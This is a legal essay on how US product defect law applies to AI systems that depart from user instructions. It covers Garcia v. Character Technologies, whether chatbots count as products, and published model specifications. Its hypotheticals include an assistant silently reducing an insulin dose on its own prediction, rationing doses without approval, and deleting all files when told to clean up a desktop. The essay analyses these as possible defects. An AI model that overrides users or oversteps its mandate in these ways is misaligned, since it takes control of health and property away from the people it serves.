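# Product defect law and AI systems that depart from user instructions

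## Departures from instructions and the three kinds of product defect

Product liability law lets people injured by defective products recover money from the makers and sellers. Courts developed it around products such as soda bottles, cars and power tools. Unlike these products, an AI system takes instructions in ordinary language and may then do something else. It may misread the request, choose its own way of meeting it, run into a limit that its maker built in, or hold back because it predicts that the user will come to harm. A *departure* is any act or omission by an AI system that differs from what its user instructed. When a departure injures someone, the product may have done exactly what its maker wanted, and following the instruction might have been worse.

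### Who can sue, and what they must prove

In the United States, product liability rules come from state law and can differ a good deal between states, as the law firm Campbell Conroy & O'Neil notes in Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026). In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a party they had a contract with, so only the dealership could sue a carmaker over a defective car, as the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). New York's highest court dropped that requirement in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which allowed both drivers and pedestrians struck by a defective car to sue the manufacturer.

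Plaintiffs can generally sue anyone in the chain of commerce, including component makers and even a retailer who knew nothing of the defect. Sharkey expects this to matter for AI, because one company often builds an application on another company's model, and the company that trained the model may be liable for a defective component.

Most product claims rest on negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty (a broken promise, express or implied, about the product's quality). In a negligence case the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. The evidence concerns conduct: what the engineers knew, what they tested, what a reasonable company would have done in their place. *Strict liability* is liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. The plaintiff must show that the product was unreasonably dangerous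 when it left the defendant's control, that it reached the plaintiff in materially the same condition, and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) has a compact version of the contrast: a general tort case turns on whether a careless act caused the harm, a products case on whether a defective product did. (That presupposes that an AI system is a product, which courts have only begun to decide.)

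Strict liability is fairly recent. Alyssa Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) traces it to Justice Roger Traynor of California, who argued for it alone in a 1944 concurring opinion and won over his court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). The reasons were practical. A manufacturer can test and track its products more easily than a customer can, and it can spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices. An injured person has little hope of proving what went wrong during manufacturing.

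A Pennsylvania case shows how far the two inquiries can differ. Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and he alleged that a user could rotate them off by accident during normal work. He sued the manufacturer, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's, and dropped his negligence claim at trial. The trial judge refused to let the defendants tell the jury that the scaffold met federal workplace rules and an industry standard, and the jury awarded $2.5 million. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Justice Mundy (2023) announced the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's judgment upholding that refusal. The lower appeals court had reasoned that compliance with standards bears on how careful the manufacturer was, and that care is irrelevant if the product is unsafe. In a negligence suit, the same evidence would have been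 an obvious defence. Other states are less severe, and Werner and Lowe's complained that the rule put Pennsylvania in "a distinct minority position".

### The three defects

A Restatement is a treatise in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the law in a given field. It binds no court until that court adopts it. The Institute published the products liability volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* in 1998, with the law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski as lead drafters. Section 2, reprinted in full in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, divides defects into three categories, all of which require the defect to exist at the time of sale or distribution.

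A product contains a *manufacturing defect* when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. The classic example is a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Comparing it with sound bottles reveals the flaw.

A product has a manufacturing defect only if it departs from its maker's design, regardless of what the user wanted. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a jury had found a manufacturing defect in a pickup truck whose rear axle assembly came apart. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial court had not asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output. Without that element, the court reasoned, a jury could mistake a design flaw for a manufacturing flaw, and the plaintiff would not have to prove that a safer alternative design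 existed, as Texas requires in design cases. An AI system can therefore disobey its user without having a manufacturing defect, if its maker designed it to do so.

A *design defect* is a flaw in the intended design that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. Under section 2, a design is defective when the seller, or a business that supplied the product earlier, could have chosen a "reasonable alternative design" that made foreseeable injuries less likely or less serious, and the product is "not reasonably safe" without it. Sullivan's case fits this category because he complained about the type of pin, which Werner had chosen on purpose, and a perfectly made scaffold would have had the same type.

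The remaining category, *failure to warn*, covers inadequate instructions or warnings. The test is the same as for design defects, except that reasonable instructions or warnings take the place of the alternative design. Suppose that a drain cleaner works well and matches its formula, but gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach, and the label does not mention bleach. A customer who breathes the gas has a warning claim even if no better formula exists.

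Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. "Foreseeable" and "reasonable" are negligence terms, and Clune reports that the drafters freely admitted moving design cases back toward negligence.

Many states still follow an older rule, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the institute published in 1965. Under it, anyone in the business of selling a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm it causes to that person or to property. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care, and even if the injured person bought nothing from it. Section 402A does not separately define the three defects. It uses the *consumer expectations test*, which treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Critics found this too vague for design cases, and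 many courts moved to a *risk-utility test*, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative.

Scholars disagree about how many states have moved away from section 402A's test for design defects, and how far. Almost every state adopted section 402A within a few years, according to Clune, but only seven now keep its classic test for design defects. Sixteen jurisdictions require a risk-utility analysis together with proof of a reasonable alternative design, and most of the rest combine the tests in some way. Pennsylvania, for example, still follows section 402A and lets plaintiffs prove a design defect under either test. Twerski, in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement*, finds that a majority of jurisdictions have adopted the alternative-design standard he helped to write, while Sharkey considers that it "has not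 been widely adopted". Part of the disagreement may come from hybrids. Clune identifies five states where jurors hear only the consumer expectations test although the plaintiff must also prove an alternative design, and these could be counted either way. Someone injured by an AI system may therefore face a different test depending on the state.

### Whose instructions the system receives

A scaffold has no instructions to weigh against one another. An AI system usually receives them from three parties. The *developer* is the company that trains or builds the system, the *deployer* is the business that configures it and offers or operates it, and the *user* is the person who gives it a task. (The companies' own terms differ. OpenAI calls a business that builds on its models a "developer", and Anthropic calls it an "operator"; both are usually deployers in the sense just given.)

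These parties can want different things. OpenAI acknowledges that deployers' and users' goals may not align, and its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks the parties' instructions. "Root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the deployer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can displace them by implication, as when a request for a realistic pirate displaces the guideline against swearing. If a deployer has forbidden what a user asks for, the deployer ordinarily prevails. The user may not know this, since deployers' instructions are typically hidden from them.

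*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith at Anthropic, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. The model should assume the airline has a legitimate business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict flight delays, and tell the customer that it cannot discuss the subject. The customer sees a departure from instructions, although the assistant is following the airline's. *Claude's Constitution* adds that the ranking of deployers above users is not strict, because users have some entitlements that no deployer can remove.

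They also want helpfulness to involve more than a ranking of instructions can supply. They distinguish it from "naive instruction-following" and include in it care for the user's "deep interests", among them long-term wellbeing. But they want the model to avoid paternalism and respect the user's right to decide matters within his or her own life. If a programmer insists on a fix that the model thinks is inferior, the model should state its objection and then make the fix. OpenAI is warier of leaving such weighing to the model. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers a small set of hard rules and many defaults that users can change. Both companies concede that their models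 do not always behave as these documents describe, so a particular departure from instructions may be what the company intended or a failure to achieve it.

### Four kinds of departure and the dosing example

In a hypothetical case, a person with diabetes controls an insulin pump through an AI assistant. One company trained the underlying model, and the pump's seller configured it. The user orders 10 units of insulin. The assistant predicts that 10 units will cause dangerously low blood sugar, so it delivers 4.

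This is a *protective departure*, made because the system or its designer judges that it serves the user's deeper interest. The user wants 10 units now, but presumably cares more about staying conscious. The same order could also lead to the same delivery for other reasons.

The assistant might try to comply and fail. It accepts the order for 10 units, makes an error converting the dose into a pump command, and delivers 4 units. Nothing in the system favoured the smaller dose. OpenAI gives "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of what it calls execution errors, where a model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out.

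The assistant might instead adopt a means or a goal that the user never approved. For example, it might detect that the cartridge is running low and give 4 units to make the insulin last until the next delivery, although the user did not ask it to ration. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

A built-in limit or refusal is another kind of departure. Suppose the pump company has capped each dose at 4 units. The assistant delivers 4 units whenever the user orders more, whatever the user's blood sugar. A refusal is the extreme case, in which the assistant delivers nothing.

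A limit and a protective departure can be hard to tell apart. If the company chose the cap to save users from overdoses, the cap is also protective, although the designer who chose it knew nothing about this user or the situation at the time. If the company chose it because the pump's motor cannot reliably push more than 4 units at once, it is only a limit. The delivery record shows 10 units ordered and 4 delivered in every version, so a plaintiff needs other evidence to find out which kind of departure occurred. Whether the assistant told the user about the change is a separate fact that matters mainly to the duty to warn.

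Either course can cause harm. Suppose the prediction is wrong because the user is about to eat a large meal that the assistant does not know about. Four units are too few, so the departure causes the user's blood sugar to climb and puts them in hospital. Now suppose the prediction is right but the assistant delivers all 10 units as ordered. The user passes out at the wheel and hits a pedestrian. Both may want to sue, and their complaint will be that the assistant obeyed. OpenAI also recognises this danger, and lists misaligned goals, execution errors and the harm a model can cause simply by following instructions.

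### The tool framing and the agent framing

AI developers describe their systems in two ways. OpenAI calls its assistant "fundamentally a tool". Askell and Carlsmith compare the deployer to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose rules of conduct take priority over the owner's. Legal writing on AI contains the same two comparisons, although the developers did not make them to settle who pays for an injury.

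In the *tool framing*, an AI system is an instrument, so its acts are attributed to the person who uses it and its defects to the company that made it. In the dosing example, the question is whether the pump and its software were defective when they delivered 4 units instead of 10.

Under the *agent framing*, a court should judge an AI system's acts as it would a human agent's, by authority, instructions and the care a reasonable person would take. On the same facts, the court would ask whether a human helper with the same order and blood sugar readings would have been entitled to give 4.

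## Whether an AI system is a product

Before a court can decide whether the insulin pump and its software were defective, it has to decide whether both are products, because strict liability covers products and not services or ideas. The pump is plainly a product, but the assistant that runs it is harder to classify. If the assistant is a service, an injured user is generally left with a negligence claim.

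The importance of whether an AI system is a product depends on the claim. In states that judge designs and warnings by reasonableness, a plaintiff who fails to show that the system is a product may be able to use much of the same evidence to argue negligence. The classification matters more for a manufacturing defect, where care is no defence, or against a deployer that innocently sold another company's faulty model. Plaintiffs typically plead both product liability and negligence and leave the court to sort them out, as New York University tort scholar Mark Geistfeld explains in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a May 2026 Consumer Finance Monitor podcast interview.

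### Mushrooms, charts and software

Section 402A does not define "product", although its commentary gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines it as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

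A book's contents are not a product just because the book is tangible personal property. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Two mushroom pickers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, but the court refused to apply strict liability because their complaint concerned the book's ideas, not its paper and binding. The judges feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay whenever a reader came to harm, even when they were not at fault. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

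Courts had reasoned differently about aeronautical charts. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the Ninth Circuit treated a chart for the Las Vegas airport as a defective product after an airliner crashed on its approach. The figures on the chart were correct, but the drawing was misleading. A side view of the descent covered 3 miles and an overhead view covered 15, yet they appeared to have the same scale. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit held Jeppesen strictly liable even though its chart accurately showed a faulty approach procedure that the federal government had designed.

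*Winter* did not reject these decisions. The court called charts highly technical tools, comparable to a compass, and compared the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It also suggested in passing that software might count as a product when it fails to yield the result for which it was designed. The distinction between charts and books makes some sense. A pilot descending through cloud uses a chart much as he uses an altimeter, with little chance to question it, while someone with a field guide can at least consult another book before eating what they have found. But the commentary to the Restatement (Third) does not accept the distinction and favors treating an error in a chart as a misrepresentation.

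They also chose not to write a rule for software because, Geistfeld says, there was too little case law. Two defence lawyers, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that for decades courts had generally treated software as a service and resolved disputes under the contract that the user accepted.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known decision on a conversational AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May. Character A.I. is an app on which users talk with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and grew attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became withdrawn and his schoolwork suffered. His therapist, who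 did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a conversation in which the character asked him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Nobody had yet presented evidence, and she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

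Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway found other courts divided over whether similar technology was a product. A California judge had described Facebook as "more akin to a service than a product", but in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court had held that the Lyft app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The claim arose from how the app worked, not from any idea it expressed.

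Conway made the same distinction among the claims in Garcia's complaint. Some allegations were about the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about its design. Garcia alleged that the app did not verify users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent material, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms such as nervous stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

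She acknowledged that the conversations may have been what ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". On this reasoning, a careful lawyer can usually describe a complaint about content as a complaint about design, since almost any harmful output is possible only because the developer left out some filter or check. Earlier courts had been less receptive. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in violent video games and films as products after a killing they had allegedly inspired.

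Conway also found that Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as the maker of a component of the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model had originated at Google and that Google had supplied technology and computing services that the app could not run without. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially participated in building the part into a product that became defective as a result. A company that only licenses a model to a deployer and takes no part in the integration would be harder to hold liable on the second ground.

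The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have constitutional protection, but had not explained how they were similar. In her view speech has to be expressive, and the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model qualified. She relied on a 2024 concurrence in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts.

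The free speech organisation FIRE called this analysis cursory in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that without constitutional protection for AI output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The argument has some force in product law too, since *Winter* rested partly on the worry about inhibiting ideas. No higher court considered it, because Conway refused to allow an early appeal and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed the case, leaving 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit.

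Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* decided. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, read it as a finding that the app is a product when the defect lies in its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as having "remained open". The first reading is closer to the order's wording, but the ruling does not bind other courts, and Garcia never had to prove that design rather than content was to blame. Other pleading rulings can settle even less. In a 2023 tentative ruling that Rulings.law published as *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a California judge let a strict liability claim proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that the Uber app was a product, and left for later whether they could prove it.

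### The social media verdict and the ChatGPT cases

Litigation in California shows that plaintiffs can win without establishing that software is a product. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state's coordinated lawsuits against social media companies, held that the platforms were not products for product liability purposes but allowed the negligence claims to proceed. In March 2026 a jury in one of those cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. Geistfeld recalls newspapers describing the 2026 verdicts as product liability decisions about defective algorithms, but the K.G.M. verdict rested on negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which urges California to treat platform features as products, concedes that the K.G.M. court was unwilling to do so.

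The court denied Meta's request to set the verdict aside. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the court reasoned that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment bars liability for harm caused by a platform's design features rather than its content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

The federal court handling the parallel cases disagreed with Kuhl about the "product" label. In 2023 it examined the platforms' functions individually and found some of the alleged defects comparable to defects in tangible property. The Chambers guide groups this decision with *Garcia*, explaining that in both cases the court declined to exclude software by definition and asked whether the design functioned like something product liability law already covers.

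As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, is a product. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). McWaters and Stubblefield take the title as a sign that courts are receptive to product claims, though the caption of an administrative order is weak evidence of that. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three other suits, partly on the ground that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google took a similar position in May, in a suit over a man's suicide, arguing that the "dynamic outputs"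 of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). More suits are coming, including eight that state attorneys general announced in October, and some legislators would prefer to settle the question by statute.

### Geistfeld's account of what makes something a product

Geistfeld first asks why it mattered that a product was tangible, a question courts had rarely needed to consider. He notes that even New York's highest court recognised only a few years ago that it had applied product liability for decades without defining a product. He answers that a manufacturer's safety decisions are "baked into" a physical thing, so someone can evaluate the thing without evaluating the manufacturer's conduct. An engineer can test whether the pins on Werner's scaffold rotate loose without knowing how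 Werner chose them. Bad legal advice leaves no comparable object to test, so a court has to ask whether the lawyer was careful.

On this account, an AI model looks much like a product. The developer makes many of its safety decisions during training, before anyone uses the model, and testers can run a fixed version thousands of times to measure how often it departs from instructions. A product can behave differently in different conditions and still have a fixed design, which weakens Google's point about dynamic outputs. Geistfeld makes a related argument about autonomy, that a company can foresee general patterns of behaviour and take precautions against them even though it may not know exactly what its system will do in a particular case.

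An AI system fits the category of product less well when a company hosts it. The company may change the model overnight, and a deployer may rewrite the hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour. A plaintiff would then have to identify which version was running when the injury occurred. The company also continues to make some safety decisions after release, such as whether to monitor for misuse, and these look more like conduct than design.

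Geistfeld also thinks that the line courts drew in the early social media cases cannot work for AI. Those courts treated the content of information as a service, to which negligence applied, and the method of delivering it as a product. But "every output from an AI model or system is information", so if information is always a service, no AI system could ever be a product. Courts therefore need a theory of which kinds of information belong in product law.

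The difference from social media supports him. On a social network other users write most of the posts, so separating content from design roughly separates what they did from what the company did. A chatbot's developer has no such third party to point to. The same training produces both the words and the manner in which the chatbot presents them. (The chart cases had already strained the distinction. The misleading scale in *Aetna* was a fault of presentation, but *Brocklesby* imposed strict liability for content that Jeppesen had taken from the government.)

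Geistfeld is trying to develop such a theory for the American Law Institute, which is preparing *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A Principles project resembles a Restatement but can address questions that courts have rarely decided. The Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024, and Geistfeld is writing it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. It covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation, privacy or copyright, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The participants include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Judge Kuhl and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who disagreed with Kuhl about social media platforms.

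The project has no official definition of a product yet. Geistfeld's first attempt to distinguish between kinds of information was "received lukewarmly", and he and Ramakrishnan revised it before a meeting of advisers in June 2026. The American Law Institute scheduled another meeting for 30 October to discuss a preliminary draft, which is open only to members and participants. The Council and the full membership must still approve any text. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade but thinks courts will begin citing drafts well before then.

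### Departures in words and departures in action

An AI system can depart from an instruction by telling the user something different or by doing something different. Suppose the assistant in the dosing example does not control the pump. The user asks it to calculate a dose with their doctor's formula, which yields 10 units. The assistant predicts low blood sugar and answers 4, and the user injects 4. In the original example, the prediction and the dose are the same, but the assistant delivers the dose by sending a command to the pump.

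The version with the pump fits product law more easily. The command moved a motor, and nobody read it or took an idea from it. A court can compare what the machine did with what its user ordered and its maker intended, much as it would with a car that accelerates when the driver brakes. Geistfeld is right that the model's output was still information, but the concern in *Winter* was that liability would inhibit the exchange of ideas, and a pump command is not part of that exchange. A speech defence would be hard to sustain for the same reason. A refusal to deliver any insulin also fits product law more easily, even if the assistant explains the refusal, because the missing insulin, not the explanation, causes the injury.

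When the assistant only gives advice, the developer can cite *Winter* and argue that the user read something, believed it and acted on it. This is a good argument if the assistant gave a general explanation of how exercise affects insulin needs and the user drew the wrong conclusion. It is weaker if the assistant gave only a figure of 4 units. A user who asks for a calculation and enters the result relies on it much as a pilot relies on an approach chart, and the assistant failed to produce the result the user had specified. So the more the user is expected to apply an output without judging it, the stronger the case for treating it as part of a product. No court has adopted this as a test for AI, but it would explain why courts treated the charts as products but not the mushroom book.

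Under *Garcia*, the plaintiff can also frame bad advice as a design defect. Rather than claim that "4 units" was bad advice, which challenges the content, the plaintiff can claim that the developer built an assistant that substitutes its own figure for the requested one with no confirmation step. That design claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss before a judge who followed Conway. This framing suits protective departures that result from a deliberate policy. An isolated error in a conversation is harder to present as a design choice, although the plaintiff could still allege that the developer left out a check that would have caught it.

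A deleted file is a harder case than an insulin dose, even though deleting is plainly an action. An insulin pump is a physical product however a court classifies its software, so a plaintiff can sue over the device as a whole. A desktop assistant that deletes files may exist only as a hosted service, with no device to sue over. The plaintiff would then have to rely on decisions such as *Brookes* that treat an app itself as a product. The lost file also might not count as damaged property, which is a separate obstacle to recovering damages.

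## Manufacturing defect as departure from the intended design

If a court accepts that an AI system is a product, a manufacturing defect claim is attractive to an injured user because the maker cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. The court identifies the maker's intended design, usually from drawings, formulas or specifications, and compares the unit that caused the injury with that design. The maker is liable if the unit differs from the design and the difference caused the injury.

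Suppose a gear in the insulin pump left the factory with teeth missing, so the motor delivers 4 units when the software commands 10. The drawings show a complete gear, and an engineer can open the pump and count the teeth. It does not matter how well the factory inspected its gears. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives a faulty sensor as another example and spends little time on hardware, because such faults closely resemble those in older products.

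An assistant may have to disappoint its user to match its design. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI runs on its models. In the test, a deployer has configured an assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The assistant passes if it writes one haiku and otherwise fails.

An assistant built to make protective departures likewise conforms to its design when it makes one. If the prediction behind the departure is wrong, whether the assistant conformed depends on how the court describes the design. The assistant followed its design when it delivered 4 units if the design was to "reduce the dose whenever the model predicts low blood sugar", but not if it was to "reduce doses that would cause low blood sugar", because 10 units would have been safe.

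An assistant that follows the user's instructions can also have a manufacturing defect. If the developer intended it to withhold dangerous doses and it delivers all 10 units the user ordered, it has departed from its intended design. The pedestrian whom the user then hits could rely on that departure to claim a manufacturing defect.

### What counts as the design of a trained model

Factory defects usually affect some units and not others, so a sound unit can serve as the standard. But unless a download is corrupt or a deployer installs the wrong version, every copy of an AI model is the same, so comparing copies won't reveal a defect.

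A court can compare ordinary software with what its programmers meant to write. Herbosch likens a traditional program to a vending machine, which gives a fixed response to a coin and a button. An AI spam filter, however, learns its rules from examples of spam and ordinary email. Its developers know what they want it to achieve, but nobody has written down how it should treat each message.

A court could treat the trained model, meaning the numerical parameters that training produced, as the design. No faithful copy could then have a manufacturing defect, because it would match the design. At the other extreme, a court could treat the developer's purpose as the design, and every harmful failure would then be a manufacturing defect. The more useful definitions of the design lie between these two.

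A written specification is the most conventional statement of the intended design. The pump company might specify that the assistant must convert each order into the correct motor command. An assistant that accepts an order for 10 units, miscalculates and delivers 4 has departed from that specification, much as a truck with a badly made axle departs from Ford's. This approach works for narrow functions but less well for a general-purpose assistant, whose developer cannot specify the right response to every request in advance.

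The intended design could also be a test threshold. A company might release a model once it handles 99% of test orders correctly. If that threshold is the design, a failure rate of up to 1% conforms to it, and a person injured by one of those failures has no manufacturing defect claim unless the released version did worse than the threshold.

Whether a model departs from its intended design can depend on what counts as the design, as results published by Guo and Wolfe in March 2026 show. They wrote 596 prompts covering 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec and had another AI model grade the responses. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore departed from its intended design on 13% of the prompts if that design is the Model Spec, but conformed if the design is a hypothetical pass mark of 85%. Guo and Wolfe caution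 against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not reflect how important each prompt is or how often such situations arise. The prompts also cover only text conversations, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an assistant would mishandle a pump.

### Published rules of behaviour

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude look like the missing design documents. The October 2025 Model Spec is fairly strict about literal instructions. OpenAI wants models to obey deployers and users unless their instructions "fall into specific categories" that call for a refusal or a safer response. But obeying an instruction includes considering its purpose. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a model that works to "understand the user's goals", clarifies assumptions and offers criticism. Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude gives more weight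 to the user's "deep interests", though it also warns against paternalism.

These rules can classify some departures quite well. For tasks with real-world effects, OpenAI wants models to minimise irreversible actions, act in proportion to the objective and avoid bad surprises. An assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting every file has plainly departed from those rules. Cutting an insulin dose to 4 units is harder to classify. The user has not asked for anything obviously forbidden, which favours obedience, but a model that notices a danger has reason to raise it. Both companies' rules seem to count against reducing the dose silently. Anthropic's programmer example suggests that the model should object and then comply, although a disputed software fix is much less dangerous than an overdose.

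A developer would have good arguments against using its rules as the benchmark. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec is "an interface, not an implementation" and describes the model rather than the whole product. OpenAI usually writes it to describe the behaviour it is aiming for zero to three months ahead. A product defect must exist at the time of sale, and a target for a later model is not the design of the model sold. The document also changes. OpenAI revised it on 18 August 2026, adding a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A plaintiff would therefore need the version that applied to the model involved in the injury.

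Still, OpenAI's own statements could help plaintiffs. The company wants the public to be able to tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", which is close to what a jury decides in a manufacturing case. It also says its models may fall short because training lags behind a revision to the rules, fails to cover an unusual situation, or produces correct answers for unintended reasons that fail elsewhere. Sometimes training inadvertently teaches behaviour contrary to the rules, which the company treats as "a serious bug". This last failure is closest to a factory error, because the company had chosen the behaviour it wanted and its production process yielded something else.

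Making published rules the measure of strict liability could have a perverse result, though. A company that writes precise rules would give plaintiffs a precise standard, while a competitor that publishes nothing, or only platitudes, would be harder to sue. (Whether the rules are also contractual promises is a separate matter.)

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Some plaintiffs can prove a defect without identifying the intended design. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) allows a jury to infer a defect from an accident "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect", if other causes were not solely responsible. Under this rule, known as the malfunction doctrine, plaintiffs can prove the defect with circumstantial evidence, such as similar accidents or the elimination of other causes, but they must still prove the rest of the case.

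State courts differ on section 3. In *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ* (1999), Justice Coleman, writing for New Jersey's highest court, adopted it as the "indeterminate product defect test". He preferred it to *res ipsa loquitur*, the negligence doctrine under which an accident can itself be evidence of carelessness. In Texas, Justice Hecht agreed in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* that circumstantial evidence is sometimes enough, but wrote that section 3 does not accurately state Texas law.

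A federal appeals court narrowed the doctrine further in August 2026 in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026). Millentine Coates alleged that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off for no reason and caused her to crash in the Virgin Islands. The airbag control module should have recorded the event but had not, and Coates argued that the missing data was equivalent to the destruction of the product. Judge Porter rejected this argument because she still had the module, and nobody had taken it apart as her own expert recommended. He predicted that the Virgin Islands' highest court would not apply the doctrine when the plaintiff could inspect the product, but acknowledged that courts elsewhere are divided. Coates would have lost anyway because the car had been on the road for 14 years, with three owners and several accidents and repairs, so she could not trace the fault to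 Ford.

People injured by AI systems may also lack a record of what went wrong. If the developer has kept the version of the model involved, a judge who agrees with Porter could require the plaintiff to test it before relying on the doctrine. But experts cannot open a neural network and find a broken part, and repeated tests produce an error rate rather than an explanation. If the developer has deleted that version, the plaintiff has a stronger argument for using the doctrine because the product is unavailable.

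Porter's reasoning about control helps these plaintiffs more. He was cautious because owners and mechanics may damage a car after it leaves the manufacturer's hands. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls or rents, and it does not wear out. Deployers and users can still affect it through their instructions, but there are fewer outside causes to rule out.

Other causes of a malfunction can be difficult to rule out. Beglinger (2019), in *A Broken Theory*, describes the case of Roland Mracek, whose surgeon was using a da Vinci robot to remove his prostate when it began displaying error messages. Restarting the robot did not help, and the team finished with ordinary laparoscopic instruments. Mracek was later readmitted to hospital with bleeding, and he developed chronic pain and erectile dysfunction. He lost his case without a trial because he had not ruled out other reasonable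 causes of the malfunction. Beglinger proposes that when a surgical robot malfunctions in normal use, courts should presume there were no such causes unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

That presumption would not solve a more basic problem for AI. Even well-made models make mistakes, so a mistake is not clearly the kind of event that ordinarily results from a defect. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) discusses a decision that rejected the malfunction doctrine because the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. A developer that had disclosed its model's error rate could likewise argue that mistakes were a known risk.

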